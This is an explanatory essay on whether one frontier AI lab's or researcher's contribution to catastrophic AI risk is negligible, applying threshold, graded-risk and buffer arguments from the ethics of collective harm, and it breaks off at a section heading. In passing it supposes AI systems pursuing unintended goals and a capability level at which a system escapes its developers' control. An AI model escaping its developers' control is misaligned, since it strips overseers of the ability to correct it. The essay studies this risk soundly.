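# Whether AI catastrophe risk rises smoothly, in thresholds or with buffers, and what that means for one lab's or researcher's contribution

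## How one lab's or researcher's share of AI risk is worked out

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some of their leaders and employees believe the technology could lead to catastrophe, and economists, philosophers and the labs themselves have tried to work out how much any one participant adds to that risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the chance of an event, or a set of related events, that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Such an event could happen because people misuse AI systems, or because developers lose control of systems that pursue goals nobody intended. The capability frontier is the level of the most capable AI system at a given time. Labs raise it by training stronger models.

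### The excuse in its strongest form

The idea that one's own part makes no difference predates AI. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish translation of a 1975 philosophy paper, begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but adds, correctly in Glover's view, that someone else will do it if he does not.

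Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered some of the ideas behind today's AI tools, used nearly the same words about his own career. In a New York Times interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He later told an interviewer in TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025) that if he had never been around, things "might have been delayed a week or two".

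Labs make their own version of this argument. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, describes the company's work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology may put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, although the same essay calls for slowing down.

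In its strongest form, the argument that one lab or researcher adds negligible risk is that others would make the same advances anyway. Several labs are working towards the same capabilities, so if one stopped, the others would bring the frontier to nearly the same place at nearly the same time. The danger comes from what the most capable systems can do, whoever built them, so the chance of catastrophe would be almost the same without that lab or researcher.

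A person can reason this way without thinking that the risk is low. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith, a philosopher then about to join the company, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks that the ordinary benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify developing superintelligence, and that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway. He still wants Anthropic to be extremely vigilant about the marginal risk it creates, and he does not call its effect negligible.

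Part of the excuse's appeal may be psychological. Wu and Gerstenberg found in *If not me, then who?* that people's judgments of responsibility depend on how easily someone else could have taken the person's place. But the excuse is a claim about how much risk a contributor adds, which is a separate matter from how much blame people assign.

The excuse's weakest premise may be that the risk is the same "whoever built them". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, like a roll of dice, because the danger depends on how developers train, inspect and safeguard their models. If he is right, a lab can raise or lower the risk without moving the frontier, and Anthropic's bet relies on this. The excuse concerns only the risk a contributor adds by advancing capabilities, which one can work out separately by holding safety practice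 fixed.

### Two questions inside the excuse

Analysts cannot observe what one lab contributed to a catastrophe that has not happened, so they estimate how much the lab changes its probability. They multiply that change by the size of the harm to get an expected contribution. Someone who raises the chance of 100 million deaths by one in a million adds 100 expected deaths, even though probably nobody will die as a result. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) gives the familiar case of a partly loaded gun, where pulling the trigger is wrong even if the gun will probably not fire.

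For AI, the change in probability depends on two things that people often run together:

- How does the chance of catastrophe change as the frontier advances? It might jump at one capability level, or it might rise a little with every advance.
- How far does the frontier move because of one contributor? It might move by the full amount of the contributor's work, or hardly at all if others would have done the same work anyway.

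Venkatesh separates two kinds of apparent powerlessness along similar lines. In the first, an act seems to make no difference because its effect is tiny, like giving each of ten thousand thirsty men one more drop of water. Philosophers disagree about whether such an act can truly make no difference, and Venkatesh leaves that dispute open. He focuses on the second kind, pre-emption, in which an act may have a large effect but someone else would have produced the same effect without it. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, a chemist named George is offered a job in chemical weapons research and knows that another scientist will take it if he refuses. George's expected difference is nil, even though the job matters a great deal.

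Pre-emption can also be partial. When a household cuts its carbon emissions under a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy permits from a fixed supply, its suppliers need fewer permits. Other firms buy the spare ones, so total emissions covered by the scheme don't change. But some emissions need no permit, so Venkatesh concludes that cutting one tonne probably reduces the total by less than a tonne. The fraction of the cut that remains is the pass-through. For AI, pass-through is the fraction of one contributor's effect on the capability frontier that remains after everyone else has adjusted.

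### The working formula

The answers to the two questions multiply:

**change in risk ≈ slope of risk at today's frontier × pass-through × size of the contribution**

A convenient unit for the frontier is a month of progress at the current pace. The slope is then how many percentage points the probability of catastrophe rises when the frontier is one month further along than it would otherwise have been. The size of the contribution is how many months the work would add if nobody else changed their own work in response.

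As an example with invented numbers, suppose each extra month of progress adds 1 percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. One lab's work would advance the frontier by 5 months if nothing offset it, but rivals would have done four-fifths of that work anyway, so the pass-through is 0.2. The lab then adds 1 × 0.2 × 5 = 1 percentage point.

If the slope is zero, the lab still moves the frontier by a month, but the new systems are no more dangerous than the old ones, so the lab adds no risk (0 × 0.2 × 5 = 0). If the slope is 1 but the pass-through is zero, every advance is dangerous, but each one arrives on the same date with or without the lab, so the lab again adds no risk (1 × 0 × 5 = 0). Either zero makes the excuse true, but a small number may not. With a slope of 1 and a pass-through of 0.02, the lab still adds a tenth of a percentage point of risk, which is 100,000 expected deaths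 for a catastrophe that kills 100 million people.

The formula is a straight-line approximation, so it works for contributions small enough that the slope hardly changes. It needs care where risk jumps, because the slope is close to zero almost everywhere and very large at one point. Someone who does not know where the jump lies has to average the slope over the places where the jump could be. Pass-through can also be below zero or above one, since rivals may speed up when a lab slows down, or slow down with it.

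*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of competing labs, has the same structure. Gan multiplies the months that extra research saves by the amount that one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe added up over time). He then divides by the number of labs, because he assumes that each carries an equal share of the industry's hazard. In his main scenario, a lab that moves one more percentage point of its computing power into capability research reaches the end of the modeled period about 0.11 months (roughly three days) sooner. His inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates of any real lab.

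### Why a lab and a researcher can get different answers

A lab's contribution is large, so its share of the risk depends mainly on whether rivals would fill the gap if it stopped. A researcher's contribution is small, and even before rivals respond, the employer can make up for the loss by hiring a replacement or giving the work to colleagues.

A researcher's pass-through is the share of their effort that remains after replacement inside the lab, multiplied by the share of the lab's effort that remains after its rivals respond. If these shares are a half and a fifth, a tenth of the researcher's effort reaches the frontier. Much of this discount would not apply to an idea that the researcher publishes and every lab adopts. Hinton's "week or two" is an estimate of the net effect, so it already includes both size and pass-through. At the invented slope of 1 percentage point per month, it would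 correspond to between a quarter and half a point, which seems too much to call negligible. However, a week's delay decades ago may not have lasted to today, since later researchers may have caught up.

An employee's effect can also differ in direction from the institution's. Carlsmith holds that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful one does harm. He thinks the particular job can outweigh this, so he does not treat whether Anthropic is good for the world overall as decisive for his own choice.

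### Marginal and average contribution

Each figure so far has been a marginal contribution, the difference one contributor makes given what everyone else does. An average contribution is the total effect of all contributors divided by their number, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose that three labs together have put the frontier 12 months ahead of where it would be without them. The average contribution is 4 months. But if any one lab had never existed, the other two would have put the frontier 11 months ahead, so each lab's marginal contribution is 1 month. The marginal contributions add up to 3 months, which leaves 9 that can't be attributed to any single lab. Kagan (2011) describes the extreme case, in which the results are bad if enough people act, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference. Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the total. If each lab supplied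 a part that the others could not do without, removing any one of them would lose all 12 months, and the marginal contributions would add up to 36.

A lab deciding whether to stop alone needs the marginal figure. A government considering a common rule that limits the speed of every lab needs the total, and a tiny marginal contribution from each lab is no evidence that the total is tiny. Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence on present knowledge, but that it does not follow that Anthropic should shut down by itself. Even if a tiny marginal contribution excuses each lab from stopping alone, it gives no lab a reason to oppose a common rule.

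### A small share and a small harm

"Negligible" can mean a small fraction of the total risk, or it can mean little expected harm. If the lab that adds 1 percentage point has a thousand researchers who contribute equally, each adds a thousandth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100,000, before accounting for replacement. If the total risk is 20 percent, that is one part in 20,000 of it, but it is also 1,000 expected deaths. If the lab's ability to replace people cancels nine-tenths of each researcher's effect, 100 expected deaths remain.

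Venkatesh lists this confusion among the errors that make people overlook their own effects, and replies, "Small effects are still effects." The arithmetic does not settle the matter against the researcher, because the slope is invented. With a slope a thousand times lower, the 1,000 expected deaths become one. But a small share is not an excuse by itself. The excuse holds only if the slope or the pass-through is extremely low, which evidence about AI development can support or undermine.

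### Three causal structures

Three accounts of how contributions lead to catastrophe give different values for the terms in the formula.

| Structure | Definition | Term it affects | What it predicts for a single contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A capability level at which the risk of catastrophe jumps, with little change on either side | Slope: near zero except at the jump | Usually no effect, with a small chance of a very large one |
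| Graded risk | Risk rises a little with every advance in capability | Slope: above zero at every level | A small effect every time, in proportion to how far the contributor moves the frontier |
| Buffer | Anything between a contribution and the outcome that reliably cancels the contribution: slack (spare capacity, waste or delay that swallows small changes) or a rival's response | Pass-through: at or near zero | Little or no effect, however steep the risk |

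Risk may rise gradually or jump at a threshold, and there may be a buffer in either case. A threshold supports the excuse that one contribution makes no difference only if the contributor has good reason to think the jump is far off or already past. The philosopher Mark Budolfson has objected that people are often fairly sure their act will not trigger a threshold, and a buffer is one reason they might be.

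A buffer is the better defence because it works even if every advance is dangerous, but it has to be reliable. George makes no expected difference by taking the job because Venkatesh stipulates that another scientist is certain to take it if he doesn't. If the chance of that were nine in ten, George would have a tenth of the effect he would have if no one else took the job, unless the replacement would have done more dangerous work than George.

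## A danger threshold whose position is unknown

If catastrophe risk jumps at a threshold, a lab can say, usually correctly, that its own work will not be the step that crosses it. Philosophers have argued over this kind of reasoning since at least 1980, when discussing whether one person who gives up meat spares any animals.

### The argument from chickens

Peter Singer claimed in *Animal Liberation* that each new vegetarian lowers demand and so reduces the number of animals farmers breed. Critics persuaded him that he had misstated the point, since one customer among millions is too few for the industry to notice. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), he answered that enough vegetarians must still make a difference, so the market must have a series of thresholds at unknown points. If one vegetarian in 10,000 makes the difference that saves 100,000 birds, and nobody knows which one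 it will be, then each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds. Singer considers that as good as saving ten birds for certain.

Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, used different figures, some of them guesses. If the average American chicken eater consumes 25 chickens a year and the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, crossing that threshold spares 250,000 chickens a year. One person who gives up chicken then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000, so the expected number spared is 25 a year, the same number that person used to eat. A higher threshold would make the chance smaller and the effect larger in the same proportion.

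Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explained why the two offset each other. His butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. It makes no difference to him whether he has sold 7 or 13, but when he has sold 25 he phones for another crate. He wants neither to run out nor to throw away rotting stock, so the size of his order roughly matches the number of sales that prompts it. Call that number T. Every T-th purchase triggers T more chickens, so each customer has a 1-in-T chance of a T-sized effect:

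**expected effect = 1/T × T = 1 chicken**

This is also the average effect, because T purchases together lead to T chickens. The customer doesn't need to know what T is.

### One catastrophe instead of many chickens

The cancellation in that formula doesn't carry over to AI. A butcher who waits for more sales places a bigger order, but a catastrophe does not get ten times worse if the danger threshold is ten times further away. A closer case is Kagan's fishing village, where people can take some extra fish without harm until, at a point nobody knows, the stock becomes too small to recover and crashes. For cases like this, where one act among n triggers the whole harm, Kagan gives each person a 1/n chance of having triggered it, so each adds 1/n of the harm in expectation.

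Isaacs, Lerner and Russell point out in *Counting Your Chickens* (2022) that even for chickens, the chance need not be exactly 1 in T. A general version has to start from what the contributor believes about where the threshold lies.

Suppose that there is no risk until the frontier passes an unknown level T, and that catastrophe then has probability q. The frontier stands at C, still below T, and a contributor would move it forward by a small amount d. The advance changes the risk only if T lies between C and C + d. The chance of that is roughly d times the probability density of T at C, which here means the chance, per unit of capability, that T lies just ahead, given that the frontier has not yet passed it. So:

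**added risk ≈ q × d × density of T at C**

In the working formula, q times the density is the slope, and d is whatever remains of the contribution after pass-through.

For example, if T is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 100 units and q is 50 percent, the density is 1/100 per unit. One unit of progress then adds 0.5 × 1 × 1/100 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points, to the risk. It would add the same amount if there were no threshold and the risk instead rose in a straight line from zero to 50 percent over the same 100 units.

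In hindsight the two cases differ, because with a threshold one unit added all 50 points and the other 99 added nothing. But a contributor has to decide beforehand, without knowing which unit that is, so the expected addition is the same in both cases. Expected risk therefore rises smoothly even though actual risk jumps. This also holds when the jump is less sharp. If the risk climbs by 50 points over a band two units wide, and the band could be anywhere in the 100, one unit still adds about half a point on average.

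For a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, half a percentage point of risk is 500,000 expected deaths, even though the contributor is 99 percent likely not to have crossed the threshold. Isaacs and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often round small probabilities down to zero when they judge expected effects by intuition. This may partly explain why contributors can treat a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold as no chance at all.

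### Who crosses first does not matter

The lab whose model first passes T is not necessarily the only one that adds risk. Kagan corrected a similar simplification in his example of a butcher's customers. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have for 66, so no single customer made a difference. Even the person who made the 50th purchase didn't, because the next customer would have taken that place. If exactly 50 people buy, every one of them made a difference, because 49 purchases would have led to only one crate.

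For AI, C in the formula should be the level the frontier would reach without the contributor, which may be well beyond today's. This level corresponds to the day's sales. If rivals would have passed T anyway, the lab that gets there first does not change whether the frontier passes T, though it may bring the danger forward. If the frontier would have stopped just short of T without a particular contributor, that contributor added the full 50 points, even if the same is true of others.

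Nobody knows exactly where the frontier would end up without a given contribution, and this uncertainty also smooths the risk. Suppose someone knows that the danger threshold T is at level 60 and thinks the frontier would otherwise end up anywhere between 50 and 70 with equal probability. One extra unit of progress then has a 1 in 20 chance of pushing the frontier past T. If crossing T raises the risk of catastrophe by 50 percentage points, that unit adds 2.5 points on average.

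Isaacs and colleagues' argument about chickens depends on this second kind of uncertainty. They let the curve relating production to consumption be arbitrarily jagged. But no buyer knows the year's total consumption to within a million chickens, so no buyer can tell which part of the curve a purchase falls on, and its expected effect is an average over many parts. In their worked example, the buyer's estimate of the total follows a bell curve around 9.6 billion with a standard deviation of 10 million. They take an economists' estimate that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens, or 0.76 per purchase. They then subtract 0.08 to account for what the buyer does know. This is the 0.04 chance that the total falls in the likeliest million-wide stretch, multiplied by a cap of two extra chickens per purchase over any such stretch. The expected effect of one purchase is therefore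 at least 0.68 of a chicken.

The penalty grows as the buyer knows the total more precisely. If the buyer knew it to within a few thousand, the bound would be uninformative, and one purchase could have almost no expected effect.

### When contributors know more about the threshold

Singer, Norcross and Kagan all limited the argument to people who don't know how close the threshold is. Singer's version holds "as long as I have no idea" whether his decision is decisive. Norcross grants that a new vegetarian has no chance of making a difference if it is certain that fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken. Kagan imagines the "New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption" phoning him and proving that there will be exactly 66 other purchases that day. A 67th purchase would then do no harm, and he accepts that it can't be condemned on the basis of its consequences.

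Knowing how close the threshold is can also raise the expected effect of a purchase. Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter that is green for most of the day, turns yellow after 24 sales, and flashes red at the 25th. Buying on green has no effect on the next order, but someone who buys on yellow knows that the purchase will trigger an order for 25 more chickens.

The same range of answers appears for AI. In each row below, q is 50 percent and the contributor moves the frontier by one unit.

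| What the contributor believes about T | Chance that T lies in the next unit | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere in the next 100 units | 1% | 0.5 |
| Certainly more than 40 units away | 0 | 0 |
| 95% likely to be more than 40 units away, otherwise equally likely anywhere in the next 40 | 0.125% | 0.06 |
| Equally likely anywhere in the next 5 units | 20% | 10 |
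| Certainly in the next unit | 100% | 50 |
| Certainly behind the frontier already | 0 | 0 |

The added risk is zero only if we are certain that the contribution won't reach the threshold T. Being 95 percent sure that T is more than 40 units away reduces the added risk from half a percentage point to an eighth of that, which is still more than 60,000 expected deaths.

In simpler settings, people can be certain that a contribution will make no difference. *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024) discusses a case by the philosopher Julia Nefsky in which three people want to buy food for two starving hikers from a vending machine. Granola bars cost $4 and the machine gives no change. Two of the three people have $5 and $10, which together buy three bars. The third has only a quarter, and adding it still buys only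 three. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) makes a similar point with a T-shirt maker whose sales never come near the level at which he would print more. In both cases people know the threshold and roughly where the total will end up.

Learning that the threshold is not in one part of the range also raises the risk assigned to the rest. In the 100-unit example, the whole range carries 50 points of risk. If someone proves that the first 40 units are safe, those 50 points are spread over the remaining 60 units, so each carries 0.83 points instead of 0.5. A lab can use this proof to excuse its work on the first 40 units, but contributors after that add more risk than they would have thought before.

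### What ignorance does not settle

Kagan assumes that a customer with no special information should treat every possible number of sales since the last order as equally likely. That is reasonable for a butcher, because the number can only run from 0 to 24. AI capability has no obvious upper end, so the probability given to each unit depends on how far ahead one looks. If T is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 1,000 units, one unit adds 0.05 points. Someone equally ignorant might instead give T a one-in-three chance each of lying in the next 10 units, the 90 after that, and the 900 after that. The next unit then adds 1.7 points, more than thirty times as much.

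A good safety record also raises the risk added by the next unit under one kind of belief and lowers it under the other. Suppose the frontier advances 50 units in the original 100-unit example and everyone can tell that it has not passed T. The threshold must then lie in the remaining 50 units, so the next unit adds 1 point, twice as much as before. With the 10, 90 and 900 belief, ten safe units reduce the risk added by the next unit to 0.28 points.

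In practice, people might know only that no catastrophe has happened. This is weaker evidence than knowing that the frontier hasn't reached T, because the frontier could have passed T without a catastrophe by luck. In the 100-unit example, if any catastrophe would come soon after the frontier passes T, then after 50 units without one there is a one-in-three chance that the frontier has already passed T, and the next unit adds about 0.67 percentage points of risk. If a catastrophe could come years after the frontier passes T, the absence of one so far is even weaker evidence.

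The half point in the example is an illustration, and the real slope could be many times higher or lower. But someone who accepts that there is a threshold and doesn't know where it is can't put the slope at zero unless they also believe the frontier won't reach the threshold.

### Several thresholds

Danger may also come in several steps. For example, one capability level might make a biological attack feasible, and another might let a system escape its developers' control. Kagan notes that when several acts each trigger part of the harm, each triggering act causes less harm, but any given act is correspondingly more likely to be a trigger.

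If five thresholds each lie somewhere in the next 100 units, and passing any one of them carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, each adds 0.1 percentage points of risk to the next unit. Together they add 0.5 points, the same as the single threshold did. The total risk over the 100 units is about 41 percent instead of 50, because the five chances overlap. With many small thresholds, the risk is hard to tell apart from a graded one even in hindsight.

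Uncertainty is also harder to resolve when there are several thresholds. A lab that proves one of the five is far away cuts its added risk from 0.5 points to 0.4. It would have to rule out all of them to reach zero, including any that nobody has thought of.

### What would show that a contribution is negligible

The number of other people involved is a poor guide to one person's chance of crossing a threshold. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, model a burger chain that slaughters its own cattle. One steer makes 4,560 burgers before waste, so one customer's chance of causing the chain to slaughter another is about 1 in 4,560, or a little higher with waste. That chance is the same whether the chain has ten million customers or twenty million. Similarly, a crowded field may mean that each researcher moves the frontier less or is easier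 to replace, but it does not make an advance of a given size less likely to cross T.

Aylsworth and Pham also object that people accept small chances of harm all the time. They imagine a dessert company that has to torture one puppy for every 100,000 servings it sells, and argue that refusing to buy a serving would take more risk aversion than people normally demand of themselves. By their figures, an average American driver has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone in the next month. Norcross gives examples in which people do object to small risks. People would be outraged if an airline knowingly flew a plane for a week with broken emergency exits, even though the chance of needing them is far smaller than 1 in 10,000.

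The size of the harm seems to explain most of this disagreement. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing one person on the road amounts to a hundred-thousandth of an expected death, while the same chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A person can accept the first risk by driving to work and still object to the second. Aylsworth and Pham conclude only that the threshold argument doesn't support a general verdict, because so much depends on the details of each case. That seems right for AI too.

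A belief in sharp thresholds therefore doesn't show that a contribution is negligible. To show that, a lab would need a reliable lower bound on T, measured on the same scale as its own progress, and a forecast that the frontier will stay below that bound, including its rivals' work. It would also need to be nearly certain of both. If the remaining doubt is spread evenly over the next 40 units, as in the table, a lab that moves the frontier by one unit would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that T is more than 40 units away to bring the expected deaths from its contribution down to around 1,000.

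The formula assumes that how far the frontier goes does not depend on where T is, and Isaacs and colleagues rely on a similar assumption for chickens. Reliable warning signs could make this assumption false. If labs could see that they were approaching T and stopped, the frontier would tend to halt below T wherever T was, and advances made before the signs appeared would add little risk. But the signs would have to come before the danger, and every lab near the frontier would have to stop when it saw them. Whether AI capabilities have sharp thresholds at all, and whether any warning signs would precede them, are empirical questions.

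## Slack that can absorb one person's contribution

Not knowing where a danger threshold lies does not excuse a small contribution, but people sometimes know enough about a system to rule out crossing one. If there is enough slack between a researcher's work and the capability frontier, the work may never move the frontier.

### The T-shirt seller

The best-known example of slack is Budolfson's T-shirt maker, Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month because they cost very little to make. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour buys the leftovers to burn in a stove. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month.

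The 18,001st sale would therefore add 5,000 shirts. By Kagan's reasoning about the butcher, a customer would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase, for an expected effect of one shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record knows that the total will almost certainly be far below 18,000. Suppose that monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which puts about 95 percent of months between 14,000 and 16,000. The chance that one purchase triggers the increase is then about 1 in 80 billion, and its expected effect is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

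Budolfson concludes that the chance of making a difference depends less on how many people are involved than on how far the likely total is from the tipping point. He compares Richard's customer to a voter in a large election who has reliable information that one candidate is well ahead.

He claims that, in general, the reliability of slack matters, not its size. Richard's surplus protects his customers because his sales are steady. If sales were equally likely to land anywhere between 5,000 and 25,000, one purchase would add a quarter of a shirt on average, even with the same print run and threshold.

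Budolfson thinks real supply chains have reliable slack at every stage. Meat goes out of date in lockers and on shelves, and firms sell it for dog food. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and feed them less when conditions worsen, so a one-cent change in the price of cattle hardly changes herd size. He argues that the effect of one shopper's choice would almost certainly disappear somewhere along the chain.

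The slack has to be extremely reliable if the harm is large. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month of something unusual, such as a celebrity wearing one of Richard's shirts, and that sales could then land anywhere between 14,000 and 24,000. One purchase now has a 1 in a million chance of triggering the larger print run, so it adds 0.005 shirts on average. This is about 80,000 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from unusual months, which the sales record gives little information about. If a researcher's work would add 1,000 expected deaths without slack, a pass-through of 0.005 would still leave five expected deaths.

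### Why chicken shops may differ

Isaacs and colleagues accept that Richard's customers make almost no difference, but deny that most chicken buyers are in the same position. They start from the evidence that large changes in demand change production. The economists' estimate of 0.76 extra chickens per purchase is below one because extra demand raises the price, which leads some other buyers to buy less. Production also falls when demand falls. When restaurant sales collapsed early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one processor smashed 750,000 unhatched eggs a week.

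They then argue from many purchases to one. The effect of a million purchases is the effect of the first, plus the effect of the second once the first has happened, and so on. If the million add 760,000 chickens, the average purchase adds 0.76, so if the first adds almost nothing, some later ones must add more than 0.76. A shopper who calls a purchase negligible therefore has to explain why it differs so much from the others.

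People usually have no specific reason to think that slack will absorb their own purchase. Spread across the United States, a million extra chicken purchases in a week come to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells meat from more than a thousand chickens a week. If the first purchase mattered far less than the rest, either three extra sales would have to greatly change how one store responds, or that store would have to respond to sales in thousands of others. Isaacs and colleagues find neither plausible, but they allow exceptions, such as an employee who knows a store's ordering policy and its sales for the month.

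Their argument from uncertainty about total consumption also suggests how much a person has to know before they can count on slack to absorb their contribution. They discuss an imaginary fast-food chain, devised by the philosopher Andrew Chignell, that orders a million chickens every month. It changes its order only if sales fall outside a band about 5,000 chickens wide, which has not happened in ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that even here, buying one chicken's worth of sandwiches raises the expected order by more than 0.08 of a chicken. To bring the effect below 0.001, a customer would have to be more than 99 percent confident that sales will fall within the middle 3,000 chickens of that band.

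Waste alone doesn't absorb the effect of one customer's purchase either. Isaacs and colleagues imagine one shop that orders exactly the number of chickens it expects to sell, and another that orders a thousand more and throws out the surplus. The second shop wastes far more, but its orders change with its sales just as the first shop's do.

McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, separate two things that people call a buffer. The first is stock that has to run down before a firm reorders, such as eggs in a warehouse that the producer refills only when it is nearly empty. This is just a threshold, and a shopper who doesn't know how full the warehouse is has the usual small chance of triggering a large order. The second is waste that occurs whether demand is high or low, and a shopper can't use it to judge the distance to a threshold. That distance also changes with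 feed prices and other costs.

They add that a purchase that triggers nothing today can still have an effect later. If a shopper leaves a chicken on the shelf, the grocer has one more in stock when the next order is due, or the one after. Votes do not carry over to the next election. Budolfson's example rules out carry-over by stipulating that Richard's shirts are so thin that they fall apart after a month.

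The objection still fails when the supply chain is long. Isaacs and colleagues imagine shops that send their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers that send theirs by skywriting, where each message gets through one time in ten. Each purchase then has, on average, 1 percent of its full effect, whether there is one purchase or a million. So if large changes in demand keep about three-quarters of their effect, the chain can't be losing 99 percent of its orders.

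### Thresholds that sit away from the forecast

Barrett and Raskoff (2023), in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, reply that 0.76 is only the average effect of many purchases. F. Bailey Norwood, one of the economists behind the figure, holds that the expected effect of a single purchase is, for practical purposes, impossible to determine.

In one example, a grocery store orders chickens in lots of 500. It sells about 9,750 a month and orders 10,000, and it will cut the order to 9,500 only if sales fall below 9,500. If sales always stay between 9,600 and 9,900, a customer who gives up chicken has no chance of changing the order. If there is a 1 percent chance of a shock that makes every sales level equally likely, that chance becomes 1 in 50,000, compared with 1 in 500 under the simple argument.

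This goes further than Budolfson, because the customer needs no inside information about where the threshold is. Stores base their orders on forecasts and tolerate small errors, so a threshold tends to lie where sales are unlikely to end up. A customer who knows this can infer that their chance of changing an order is lower than the simple argument assumes.

In the example store, each purchase adds about 0.01 of a chicken. If every store worked the same way, a million extra purchases spread thinly across the country would add about 10,000 chickens, far fewer than 760,000. The dispute therefore depends on whether 0.76 still holds when demand shifts by only half a percent. Isaacs and colleagues assume it does, while Barrett and Raskoff accept it only for sufficiently large numbers, and neither paper includes a measurement at that scale. McMullen and Halteman describe stores whose checkout systems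 record every sale and reorder automatically, which would leave little room for this kind of slack.

Intuition is a poor guide to whether a threshold is far enough away to ignore. In *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, Michaelson imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he sells 23 in a day and throws out what remains. The other customers' purchases follow the roll of two twelve-sided dice, so they usually total about 13. One more purchase triggers an order only when the others total 22, which happens in 3 of 144 rolls, or about one day in 48. At 25 chickens per order, the expected effect is about half a chicken, but Michaelson infers that the purchase does far less harm than killing one. If the butcher reordered only after 26 sales, the effect would be zero, because sales could reach at most 25.

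### Slack that defeats a whole group

Slack also depends on what other people do. The philosopher Richard Chappell points out in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that Budolfson's argument needs total consumption to be stable or predictable, and that social movements make it less so. Someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons should be unsure how many others are about to do the same. Researchers considering leaving a lab over safety are in a similar position, since their colleagues can see much of the same evidence.

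Chappell separately compares how many people would have to change their behaviour to use up the slack with how many would be willing to. Suppose a lab could lose 50 researchers without slowing down and only 10 would ever leave for moral reasons. Then all 10 could leave without effect, so what each person should do doesn't conflict with what they should all do together. If 100 might leave, nobody can be as sure that the slack will hold, and each departure has some chance of mattering.

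The second half of this argument may skip a step, because a group can be large enough to exhaust the slack and still be very unlikely to do so, which keeps each member's expected effect small. But the argument does show that a hundred researchers would be wrong to each cite the same spare capacity as though nobody else were relying on it.

### Review queues and what reaches a product

Before a researcher's work inside a lab affects the frontier, colleagues review it, it competes for computing power, and it has to be ready when a training run starts. Most of the detailed evidence on such stages comes from ordinary software companies.

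Review looks like a natural place for slack. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before it is merged. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools.

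The company approached its target in the tenth month. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and automated review soon covered more of them than human review did. The extra changes did not pile up in the review queue, as they would have if it had been reliable slack. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates at which developers reversed or repaired merged changes stayed flat.

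This evidence comes from one company that gave its engineers unlimited AI tools and let them choose when to adopt them. Still, it suggests that a review queue absorbs extra work only as long as managers are willing to let work wait, and managers at a lab in a race might not be. A lab that relaxed its reviews to keep up would also be changing its safety practice, which the working formula holds fixed.

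Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a much larger loss between writing code and releasing it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits, which are saved batches of changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, so the percentage gain in releases was about a sixth of the gain in commits. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps did not rise.

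A sixth is a large discount, but far from the near-total loss in Richard's basement. It is also the average result of a large increase in work, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of one small addition. Demirer and colleagues studied public code and consumer apps, and warn their estimates may not carry over to other fields.

They attribute the loss to human bottlenecks. AI multiplied the amount of code, but people still had to review it and prepare releases. The one-sixth figure is therefore a poor estimate of a researcher's pass-through, because a researcher also brings judgment and review time. If a lab is short of these, adding a researcher eases the bottleneck and losing one makes it worse.

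### Limited computing power

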